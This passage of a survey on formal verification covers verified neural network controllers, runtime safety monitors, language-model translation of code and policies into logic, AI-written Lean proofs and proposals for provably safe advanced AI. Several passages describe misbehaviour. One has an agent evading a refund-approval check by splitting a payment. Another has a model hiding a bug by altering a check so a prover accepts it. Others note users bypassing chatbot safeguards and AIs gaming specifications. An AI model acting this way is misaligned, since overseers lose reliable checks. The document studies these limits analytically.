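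In exchange, the user has to trust Marabou, Vehicle's compiler and the file that connects them. Imandra accepts the axiom without checking that Marabou ever proved it. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the verified network file, and the proof fails if the file changes. Imandra has no such link yet, so a team that retrains its network and forgets to run Marabou again will still see "proved".

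A badly written axiom is worse. If a reversed inequality makes the property impossible for any function to satisfy, Imandra can prove anything from the axiom, including that the car stays on the road in any wind. Isabelle is a little safer because it keeps the property as a named assumption in every later theorem, so a reader can see what the theorem depends on.

The paper, co-written by Imandra's co-founder Grant Passmore, proposes to remedy this by importing Marabou's certificates and checking them with Imarabou, the verified checker. Users would then no longer have to trust Marabou's search, though they would still have to trust the compiler.

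### A drug-dosing device

The paper's second example is a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network sets each dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to keep the concentration below a dangerous level at every moment, including between doses.

The network's property is that the current concentration plus the peak concentration the new dose would reach on its own never exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 20 and the patient is at 15, the new dose may add at most 5 at its peak. The proof also requires enough time between doses for each one to pass its peak. The concentration from earlier doses is then already falling when the next dose arrives, so the total never exceeds the current concentration plus the new dose's peak.

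This took about 1,200 lines in Rocq, which has the necessary library for derivatives and logarithms; Imandra does not have one yet. The researchers trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes and verified it with Marabou.

The theorem rules out overdoses in a standard but simplified model that treats the body as a single volume of blood. In this model, the network also receives the exact concentration, without the measurement error that the car example allows for. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the property but leave the patient's infection untreated.

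### Deriving the condition from the physics

In both examples, somebody had to work out which property the network needed. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive that property from a proof about the physics. Differential dynamic logic is used to reason about systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, and its theorem prover is KeYmaera X.

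A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how this works. A car approaches a slower one at a closing speed of v, can brake at a rate of B, and makes a new decision every T seconds. To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of more than v²/2B. Braking is always allowed. Coasting is allowed only if the gap will still be large enough at the next decision:

gap − vT > v²/2B

With v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 and T = 1, braking takes 10 metres and coasting for a second takes another 10, so the car may coast only if the gap is more than 20 metres. Such a list of permitted actions is called a control envelope. KeYmaera X proves that a car which starts with enough room and keeps to the envelope never crashes, however long the trip. The tool ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that the network must satisfy in every state from which a crash is still avoidable.

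The formula contains v², but most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines and pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some counterexamples will be false because the lines only approximate the curves. A ReLU network behaves as a single linear function around each counterexample, so an SMT solver can check that region exactly using only the few input variables. The method is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks.

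They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLUs. There is one network for each previous piece of advice, and they checked eight. They used a control envelope for aircraft that Jeannin and colleagues, including Mitsch and Platzer, had already proved safe. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
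|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 21 minutes | 0 |
| do not descend | safe | 17 minutes | 0 |
| the other six | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one counterexample, a network that has already told the pilot to climb then tells the pilot to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two "safe" results assume that the other aircraft flies level. When it could climb or descend, these two networks also had counterexamples. The "safe" results also leave out "clear of conflict", so they do not rule out a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should.

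The same method showed that a network for steering an airship performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because rare gusts could make it fail. Simulation with random winds had not revealed this.

Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber's team joined the proof about the physics to the proof about the network by hand, so no program checked that the two used the same condition. Vehicle automates that step, but unlike Teuber's method, the verifiers connected to it cannot yet handle conditions such as the one with v². Teuber is an author of both papers.

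### Following the closed loop through time

Another group of tools analyses the network and the physics together. They start with a set of possible states and repeat three steps: calculate every output the network could give, calculate every state the system could reach before the next decision, and use the result as the new starting set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

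The sets are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose a controller halves a car's distance from the centre line at each step, so that next x = x − x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, the correction x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that treats x and x/2 as unrelated computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next x. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, while the real car is within 0.001 of the centre line. Tools such as NNV and CORA avoid this failure by tracking how the controller's output depends on the state. But every curve they approximate still adds a little excess, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

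Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a competition in which five such tools tried 12 benchmark systems. These are some of CORA's results:

| System | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 5 s | proved | 30 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | proved | 423 s |
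| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Airplane | 2 s | refuted | 3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | 100 s |

In the docking task, simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set "explodes over time", so CORA could neither prove nor disprove that the spacecraft was safe. The two robot networks do the same job, but the one whose training took whole sets of states into account was about 200 times faster to verify. This suggests that developers who want a proof should plan for it when they train the network.

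The short periods are the main weakness. The cruise-control result covers only the first five seconds of a single event, in which the car in front brakes from a gap of 79 to 100 metres. However, the tools need no invariant or control envelope, and using them takes little expertise in theorem proving. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on the same 12 systems, but NNV was not among them.

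The competition also produced two real mismatches. One tool, immrax, models the network's output as changing continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each output fixed until the next decision, so its results differed from the other tools' on two systems. The second mismatch is in the units. Both years' reports list collision-avoidance advice such as "Descend at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound, while Teuber and colleagues give the same advice in feet per minute. The error may be only in the text, but if a tool used the printed units, its analysis would treat every pilot as failing to comply.

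A verifier can also cover several steps if one query contains several copies of the network. Amir, Corsi and colleagues did this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) for a small wheeled robot with seven laser distance sensors. They trained 780 networks, each of which reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. They then used Marabou to search for situations in which a network would drive the robot straight into an obstacle when it could have turned away. Marabou found such a situation for 752 networks. Only two networks also passed further checks for endless turning on the spot. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that the rejected networks were faulty.

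To connect one step with the next, the researchers set the angle between neighbouring sensors to 30 degrees, the same as the robot's turn. After a right turn, each sensor therefore repeats its neighbour's previous reading, except for one sensor whose reading is new. Solving time still rose quickly with the number of steps. Queries about one step took seconds, while about 29% of those about 12 steps reached the 12-hour time limit. The two surviving networks are also not proven safe in general, because the collision checks cover only one step.

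### Monitors that can take over

If a network is too large to verify or has known faults, a small verified program can supervise it while it runs. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the same job as the high-performance controller.

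In the cruise-control example, the monitor can use the envelope directly. Suppose the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the gap is 18 metres and the network's output is to coast. After one second of coasting, the gap would be 8 metres, too short to stop in, so the monitor brakes immediately and the car avoids a crash with 8 metres to spare. This works with any network, including one that has just been retrained.

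The guarantee depends on the monitor detecting danger while the car still has room to stop. A monitor that waited until the gap fell below 5 metres would detect every dangerous situation, but too late to prevent a crash at this speed. The guarantee also depends on the physical model being accurate. If ice reduces the braking rate from 5 to 2, the car needs 25 metres to stop instead of 10, and the monitor would intervene too late.

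The system also needs a safe fallback. Braking suits a car with nothing close behind it, but braking hard in front of a lorry may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The switching rule therefore has to be designed for each system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the safe controller may perform worse than the network, so a monitor that intervenes too often removes most of the network's advantage.

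Some monitors use a second neural network to judge whether a state is safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) warns that such a monitor gives no guarantee of correctness unless someone verifies that network too. Even a simple monitor needs the gap and the closing speed, which in many cars come from a camera and a neural network.

### Specifying what a camera should see

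The rule "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" looks like an ordinary verification goal:

**for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian ahead, then the system brakes**

The second half is easy to formalise, since braking is a signal to the car. The first half is the obstacle because there is no formula for it. Such a formula would have to cover a pedestrian partly hidden behind a van or carrying an umbrella at night. A collection of labelled photographs cannot replace it, because the collection covers only the photographs in it. Vehicle does not solve the problem either. Daggitt and colleagues state that it is not easily applicable to computer vision, which has no clear criterion of correctness.

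One way round this is to learn the missing condition. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network from Audi that uses camera images to calculate where a car should go next. They trained an additional component, attached near the network's output, to recognise a property of the scene. For pedestrians, the goal would become "if the component detects a pedestrian, the system brakes". A verifier can check this starting from the values in a late layer instead of millions of pixels, given an assumption about which values can occur there. But if the component misses a pedestrian, the condition is false for that image and the goal holds whether or not the car brakes.

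*Generate and Verify* (2020) instead starts from a description of the scene. A generative network turns a few meaningful numbers, such as an object's position and angle, into an image, and the verifier checks every combination of these numbers within a range. The correct answer is known because the image is generated from these numbers, and people can view any counterexample as an image. The proof applies to a real camera only if the generated images cover what the camera would produce, which they won't if, for example, the generator never learned to draw rain.

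Other researchers have modelled a laser scanner from the laws of physics, or replaced the perception system with a simpler approximation of its behaviour. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises these methods for not accounting for differences between the model and real data.

The crosswind proof suggests a more modest approach, treating perception as a sensor with limited error. The proof requires only that readings are never off by more than 0.25, so a camera would do as well as a laser if its error stayed within that limit. But a camera's error limit usually comes from statistics. If tests show that the limit holds for 99.9% of images, then at ten images a second it would still be violated about 36 times an hour, and the induction needs it to hold every time. Violations may also cluster, for example when the sun is low.

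Engineers can sometimes write a safety rule without using the word "pedestrian". "Brake if anything is within 10 metres" refers only to a distance, which a laser scanner measures directly. Amir's team could write formal collision checks for their robot because its sensors measure distance in this way. But a car that followed this rule would also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and it would not slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road.

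## Translating code and policies into logic with language models

Most programmers write in languages such as Python or Java, and most companies write their policies in English. Imandra can reason about either only after someone translates it into IML. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of code or prose into a formal model or specification, now usually by a language model. It lets people who have never written formal logic use formal methods, but only if the translation preserves the source's meaning. A prover cannot check this because it works only with the formal text.

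### From Python to IML

CodeLogician is Imandra's tool for translating Python programs. In the more common arrangement, a language model writes code and a verifier accepts or rejects it. Lin and colleagues instead have the language model build a formal model of an existing program, which ImandraX, the current version of the prover, can then answer many questions about. The process runs roughly as follows:

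1. The language model collects the program's types, its control flow and the other files it depends on.
2. It rewrites the program without side effects. Loops become recursive functions, and code that changes stored data becomes a function that takes the old data and returns the new.
3. ImandraX checks whether it can admit the result. If types clash, a definition is missing or a function might not finish, the language model gets the error message and tries again. It can also ask a person for help.
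4. The language model proposes verification goals, and ImandraX tries to prove or refute them.
5. ImandraX divides the inputs into regions, and a separate program writes a Python test for each one.

The shop from the earlier examples might add up the discounts on a basket of orders with a loop:

```
total = 0
for order in basket:
    total = total + discount(order)
```

In outline, the translation is:

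```
total_discount(basket):
    if the basket is empty, return 0
    otherwise, return discount(first order) + total_discount(the rest)
```

This form suits proof by induction. To prove that a basket of n orders never gets more than 20n in discounts, ImandraX only has to show that an empty basket gets 0 and that each added order increases the total by at most 20.

Real programs consist of many files that import one another. CodeLogician translates each file's dependencies before the file itself, and when a programmer edits a file, it retranslates only the files that the change affects. If it cannot parse the new version, it keeps the last working model and records the error. This is convenient during development, but until someone fixes the error, any result reported as "proved" applies to the old code.

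Lin and colleagues aim CodeLogician at business logic and similar application code. Code close to the hardware would also need a formal model of the machine's memory and instructions, which CodeLogician does not supply.

### Calls to outside code

Suppose the shop's program calls an outside service, `convert`, to turn euros into pounds. CodeLogician can declare `convert` as an opaque function, with a type but no definition. ImandraX must then allow for any result from `convert`, so it will refute the goal "the converted price is never negative" with a counterexample in which `convert` returns −5.

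The user can add an axiom that `convert` never returns a negative number for a non-negative amount. The goal is then a theorem. But if the real service returns −1 when it is out of order, the axiom is false and the shop may charge someone −£1.

An opaque function also has no code to run, so the model can no longer produce complete tests. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish models that ImandraX has only admitted from models that it can execute. For common mathematical functions, they supply executable approximations, such as x − x³/6 for the sine of x. At x = 1, this gives 0.833, close to the true value of 0.841. At x = 3, it gives −1.5, although sine is never below −1, so a theorem that relies on this approximation has to limit x to a range where the error is known to be small.

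### How a translation goes wrong

When the prover admits a model, this shows that the model is well formed, but not that it matches the source. Suppose the shop awards loyalty points with the Python expression `round(amount / 20)`. Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so an order of £50 earns 2 points. If the translator assumes that halves always round up, the model will award 3. The prover will still admit this model because it is well typed and finishes on every input, and a test with an order of £21 will miss the error because both versions give 1 point.

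A language model can introduce errors while trying to get Imandra to accept its translation. Imandra rejects the earlier function that counts down from x and stops only at 0, because it never finishes when x is −1. A language model told to fix the error will probably change the test to "x is 0 or less", and Imandra will accept the new version. The Python program still runs forever on −1, and the change hides this bug from the programmer.

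A faithful translation of code has to reproduce its bugs. If a shop's code gives a discount on orders over 50 and a comment beside it says 100, the formal model should use 50 and the specification should probably use 100. A language model that derives both from the code may use 50 in both, and the proof will succeed without revealing the discrepancy. The specification therefore needs a separate source, such as the sales manager.

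The best protection against a faulty translation is to run the translated model and the original program on the same inputs. One test per region covers every branch of the model, but may miss a branch that exists only in the original. A coverage tool, which records the lines of Python that ran, can reveal the missed branch. Another safeguard is to make two translations independently and use the prover to check whether they agree on every input. If they differ, as they would on an order of £50 in the loyalty scheme, the prover returns that order as a counterexample, and running the Python program on it shows which translation is wrong. Two translations by the same language model may still share a mistake.

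Lin and colleagues are developing a companion tool, SpecLogician, for systems without an authoritative specification. It is meant to build and refine specifications from tests, logs, records of past runs and any partial specifications. They describe its aims but report no results. Logs are a risky source because they record what the system did, including its mistakes. If the shop's server has always given premium customers a discount on refunds, a specification inferred from its logs may require that discount.

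### The netting engine

A case study by Lin and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell what has been proved. A clearing house stands between traders and reduces the number of payments by netting them. If A owes B 100, B owes C 50 and C owes A 30, then A can pay 70, of which B receives 50 and C receives 20. CodeLogician examined a short Python program for this, with the requirements that the net positions add up to zero and that netting not increase anyone's exposure.

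The paper reports that a single trade violates the exposure requirement. The trade has an amount of −10,834, and its payer and receiver have the same (blank) name. The paper gives the exposure as 10,834 before netting and 21,668 after. But the printed function subtracts the amount from the payer and adds it to the receiver, so the result is 0 when they are the same party. The full program in the paper's appendix would also refuse the trade, because it rejects negative amounts and trades with oneself.

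The printed check for exposure has a more serious fault. It requires the sizes of all the net positions to add up to no more than the sum of the trades. The check fails even for a single payment. If A pays B 100, the positions are −100 and +100, and their sizes add up to 200. The check counts each payment twice after netting but once before, so halving the total after netting would correct it.

According to Lin and colleagues, Imandra proved the requirement after the program was changed to reject negative amounts and use decimal arithmetic. Neither change affects the trade between A and B, so the theorem must either use a different formula from the printed check or describe a different program. The paper doesn't print the formal version, so readers can't tell which.

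The other fault they report, in the arithmetic, is real. If A pays 0.1 to B and 0.2 to C, the three positions in ordinary Python arithmetic add up to about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. The program's check allows a difference of up to 10⁻¹⁰, so this example passes. But with amounts around a billion, one rounding error can be hundreds of times larger than that limit.

### A benchmark with its own tool as the answer key

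Lin and colleagues also tested how well language models reason about code without a prover. They wrote 50 Python programs modelled on real systems, such as a warehouse controller and a reactor safety system, and asked three questions about each. Five language models answered from the source code alone: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok Code Fast 1. Four other language models graded the answers on seven scales from 0 to 1. The five models' overall averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.60.

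| Ability | Average score |
|---|---|
| Counting the distinct behaviours | 0.186 |
| Covering all the behaviours | 0.490 |
| Finding edge cases | 0.597 |
| Stating exact conditions | 0.613 |
| Reaching the right conclusion | 0.635 |
| Identifying decision boundaries | 0.695 |
| Following control flow | 0.746 |

The paper's main result is that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points between the language models' scores and 1.0. CodeLogician scores 1.0 because its own answers were the answer key. If it had mistranslated a program, a language model that read the Python correctly would have lost marks. The benchmark therefore cannot detect CodeLogician's translation errors, which are the main risk in using the tool.

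Some of the disputed answers would be easy to settle. For one data protection program, Imandra proved that a privacy rule always holds, while a language model gave a supposed counterexample. Anyone could run that counterexample through the original Python program.

The lowest score also depends heavily on the marking formula, which is

score = 1 / (1 + log₂(d + 1))

where d is the difference between the answer and Imandra's count of regions. One question was about a program that approves transport routes, and asked how many scenarios exist for sea transport under geopolitical tension. Imandra counted 117. GPT-5.2 answered 3, which the formula marks at 0.13, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60, which it marks at 0.15. An answer of 116 would get only 0.5. The average of 0.186 corresponds to missing the count by about 20.

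It is also unclear whether 117 is the only right answer. Imandra divides the discount rule into four regions, or three if it merges those with the same discount, and either count is defensible. Most models still made a real mistake on the transport question. They multiplied the number of options in categories such as weather and cargo type but ignored numerical thresholds, such as a cargo value of 100,000, that also change the outcome.

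They did better when the logic was explicit. All five found the two situations in which the program rejects air transport for standard cargo. A third question asked whether valuable, urgent cargo always gets emergency routing on an approved air route. The program requires any three of four conditions, which are a value above 100,000, a deadline under 24 hours, a cost below 1,000 and a journey under 72 hours. Valuable, urgent cargo meets the first two, and flights in this program meet the fourth because they take at most 24 hours, so the answer is yes whatever the cost. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right, Claude Opus 4.5 first answered no and then corrected itself, and Grok Code Fast 1 got it wrong.

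Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to fundamental limits of current language models. The experiment can't establish that, because the models could only read the code. A coding agent with access to Python could have run the code on every combination of categories, with values on each side of every threshold. The five models also date from late 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

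*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tests five models without a circular answer key. The models have to prove that two programs are equivalent, for 100 pairs in each of two settings, and a verifier checks the proofs. In one part of the test they work without feedback, and in another they can revise their proofs with the verifier's help. Because all the pairs are equivalent, the test measures whether models can prove a true claim, but not whether they can recognise a false one. A model that always answered "equivalent" would be right every time, though it would still have to produce a valid proof for each pair.

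### Checking answers and actions against a written policy

Companies can use the same approach to check what a chatbot tells customers. Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. Suppose the shop's policy reads: "Customers may return an item within 30 days if it is unopened, or within a year if it is faulty." A language model translates this once, and the shop's staff review the result:

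**refund allowed exactly when (days ≤ 30 and unopened) or (days ≤ 365 and faulty)**

When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the customer's situation and the chatbot's claim into the same terms. An SMT solver then answers two questions. Can the rule, the facts and the claim all be true together? Can the rule and the facts be true while the claim is false? In each of these examples, the chatbot has promised a refund:

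| Customer's situation | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened, 10 days | yes | no | The claim follows from the policy. |
| Bought 400 days ago | no | yes | The claim contradicts the policy. |
| Opened, 10 days | yes | yes | The facts are not enough. |

For the opened item, the solver's solutions show that the claim is true if the item is faulty and false otherwise, so the chatbot should ask whether it is faulty.

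Ambiguous policies are harder to translate. "The shop accepts unopened items and faulty items with a receipt" may require a receipt for both kinds of item or only for faulty ones. If the translator picks one reading without flagging the ambiguity, every later verdict will follow that reading exactly, even if it is the wrong one. A safer system would translate both readings and have the solver search for a case where they differ, such as an unopened item without a receipt. The shop's manager can then decide whether to accept that item without having to read any logic.

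An agent's proposed actions are easier to check than a chatbot's prose. If an agent asks to run `refund(order 812, £40)`, the amount is already a number and the date of purchase can come from the shop's database, so only the policy needs translating into logic. The check can run before the action, much like the monitors that supervise a neural network controller. But it enforces only what the policy covers. If the rule is that refunds over £100 need approval, an agent could pay out £900 without approval in nine refunds of £100, and each would pass the check.

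Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, measured how well this kind of checking works on explanations of code. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent and explain why. A language model then turned the code and the explanation into simple logical facts, such as "the value of `a` on line 1 reaches line 3". The logic engine Soufflé used these facts to determine whether the two pieces of code end with the same results.

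In one case, the agent declared two programs equivalent because one called `has_value` and the other called `IsEmpty`, which are opposites by common convention but were not in this code. The checker rejected the answer because it treats functions with different names as different by default.

The agent gave 8 wrong answers to 20 questions, and the checker caught 6 of them. It also rejected 3 of the 12 right answers. The full results are more informative:

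| Agent's answer | Number of cases | Checker agreed | Checker disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Equivalent", and right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| "Equivalent", but wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "Not equivalent", and right | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| "Not equivalent", but wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A program that answered "not equivalent" to every question would also have caught 6 of the 8 wrong answers. The checker's main advantage over such a program is that it confirmed three claims of equivalence, all correct. That is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show how often a confirmation would be wrong. One of the correct answers it rejected concerned a program changed only by replacing a `switch` statement with a chain of `if` statements.

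The checker tests whether the conclusion follows from the extracted facts, but not whether those facts are true of the code. If the language model invented a fact, the checker could confirm a false answer. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the facts to future work.

Missing facts caused more trouble in a second experiment, in which an agent explained memory errors in 100 runs. People judged 88 of the explanations valid, but the checker confirmed only 18 of those. The explanations contained the necessary claims, but the language model often left some out when it translated them. Combining the facts from five translations raised the number confirmed to 36.

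### The cost of finding a proof

Writing proofs used to take the most work in formal verification, and language models have greatly reduced that work. The clearest evidence is a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Mathematicians expected a computer-checkable version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote one in Lean in 11 days, and Anthropic published it in September 2026.

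*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes a still larger project, in which staff and agents at Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof is spread over more than 500 articles.

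| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The fall from 11 days to 28.7 hours exaggerates the saving, because far more agents worked at once in the second run. A better measure is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, that the agents wrote. The first run produced about 6 billion tokens and the second about 2 billion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the second run's output would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the text the agents read.

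The second run also had a head start. Martin and the rest of the team gave the agents 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. Choosing good intermediate statements is a large part of the work in any long proof.

Formalizing a proof can also expose errors in the source. Axiom found 34 places where the published argument for the classification needed a noteworthy change, besides many misprints and missing conditions. For one of these places, concerning the Unbalanced Group Theorem, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a problem with a published argument and uses a different one. Mathematicians want a translator to repair such faults in a proof as long as the theorem stays the same, but a program translated for verification needs to keep its faults.

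### Confirming that the right statement was proved

Once an AI system has produced a proof in Lean, people still have to check what it proves. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This short Lean statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no correct proof of it can exist.

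An error that makes a statement too strong shows up this way, because every attempt to prove the statement fails, but an error that makes it too weak does not. If the condition read "n = 4" instead of "n ≥ 3" and the numbers had to be positive, the statement would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

This risk was easy to remove for Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the theorem that experts had checked, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in its 13 million lines.

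The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check in this way. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family, and most of these are not in Mathlib. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

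That evidence rules out only one kind of error in the definitions. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. If a definition were so broad that the list included things it should not, the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

Sometimes the formal statement openly differs from the informal one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it did.

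Even running the check can be difficult. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof, and he declined to comment on it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

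Verified software should also benefit as proofs take less work to produce. Martin Rinard of MIT gave a talk on Axon, a verified compiler that uses Lean and the coding agent Claude Code, at the June 2026 workshop where Sistla and colleagues presented their study. Compilers are a favourable case because they all share the same short main requirement, which is that the translated program must behave like the original.

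Most programs have no such ready-made statement. Mathematicians had to state Fermat's Last Theorem correctly in Lean only once, but a shop has to state its own discount rule and check that statement again whenever the rule changes. If an agent can prove a hundred properties of the shop's software overnight, and the sales manager needs ten minutes to decide whether the shop wants each one, the review takes more than sixteen hours, however fast the prover is.

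## Can advanced AI be proved safe?

Some researchers want formal proof to be the main safeguard for AI systems that may become more capable than people. They argue that no one can prove a false theorem, however intelligent they are. If a powerful AI has to supply a proof that its plan is safe, and a simple program checks every step of the proof, people can use the plan without trusting the AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) gave the boldest version of this argument in *Provably safe systems*, calling their approach the only path to AI that people can be certain of controlling. A year later, they and 15 other researchers published a more cautious version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of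 its release.

The argument has four premises:

1. People can state precisely which outcomes are unacceptable.
2. They can model the relevant part of the world well enough to tell which actions lead to those outcomes.
3. Someone, or some AI, can find a proof or a reliable limit on the risk.
4. The system that runs is the one the proof describes.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

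The specification takes the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model, and returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if it falls within a permitted range. An ordinary proof is the special case of showing that the probability of a violation is 0.

Many of the network properties discussed earlier, such as the ACAS Xu property about the score for "clear of conflict", need no world model because they only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Proving that two aircraft never collide does require a model of how aircraft move, because collisions happen outside the network.

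Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
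| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

The highest level for world models, level 5, uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The theorem that no discount exceeds 20 is close to this, since it holds whatever the customers do. For verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. But a level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe in the simulator.

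### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. A customer who pays the full price would be better off with a discount, but the shop has not harmed her if the full price is the default. Someone still has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that doing this in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

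Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, gives an example of a complete specification. In words, it runs:

**the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI's control who would not have come to harm if the AI had done nothing is below 1 in 10,000**

Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing prevents it from being blamed for every nearby accident, but it can also miss harm the AI causes. Suppose an AI runs a power grid that would fail without a controller. If the AI carelessly causes a blackout, the blackout doesn't count as harm, because it would also have happened if the AI had done nothing. Comparing the AI with the grid's human operators would avoid this problem, but would require a model of the operators.

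Critics of formal specifications also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A substitute for "harm" may work well in normal conditions but fail when a capable AI searches through millions of plans for one that satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and conclude that a specification for such an AI has to be very accurate.

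One of their replies draws on the work of Sanjit Seshia, a co-author, who recommends specifying the whole system instead of each part. For a self-driving car, the requirement that it never hits anyone can be written in terms of positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define which images contain a pedestrian. The specification is therefore easier to write, but the proof still needs a limit on the camera's errors.

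Tegmark and Omohundro reply that verification need not begin with "don't harm humans", because many narrower properties are easy to state and worth proving. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety need formal specifications too. That seems only partly right, because people can recognise a harmful answer without defining harm, though they can judge only the answers they see.

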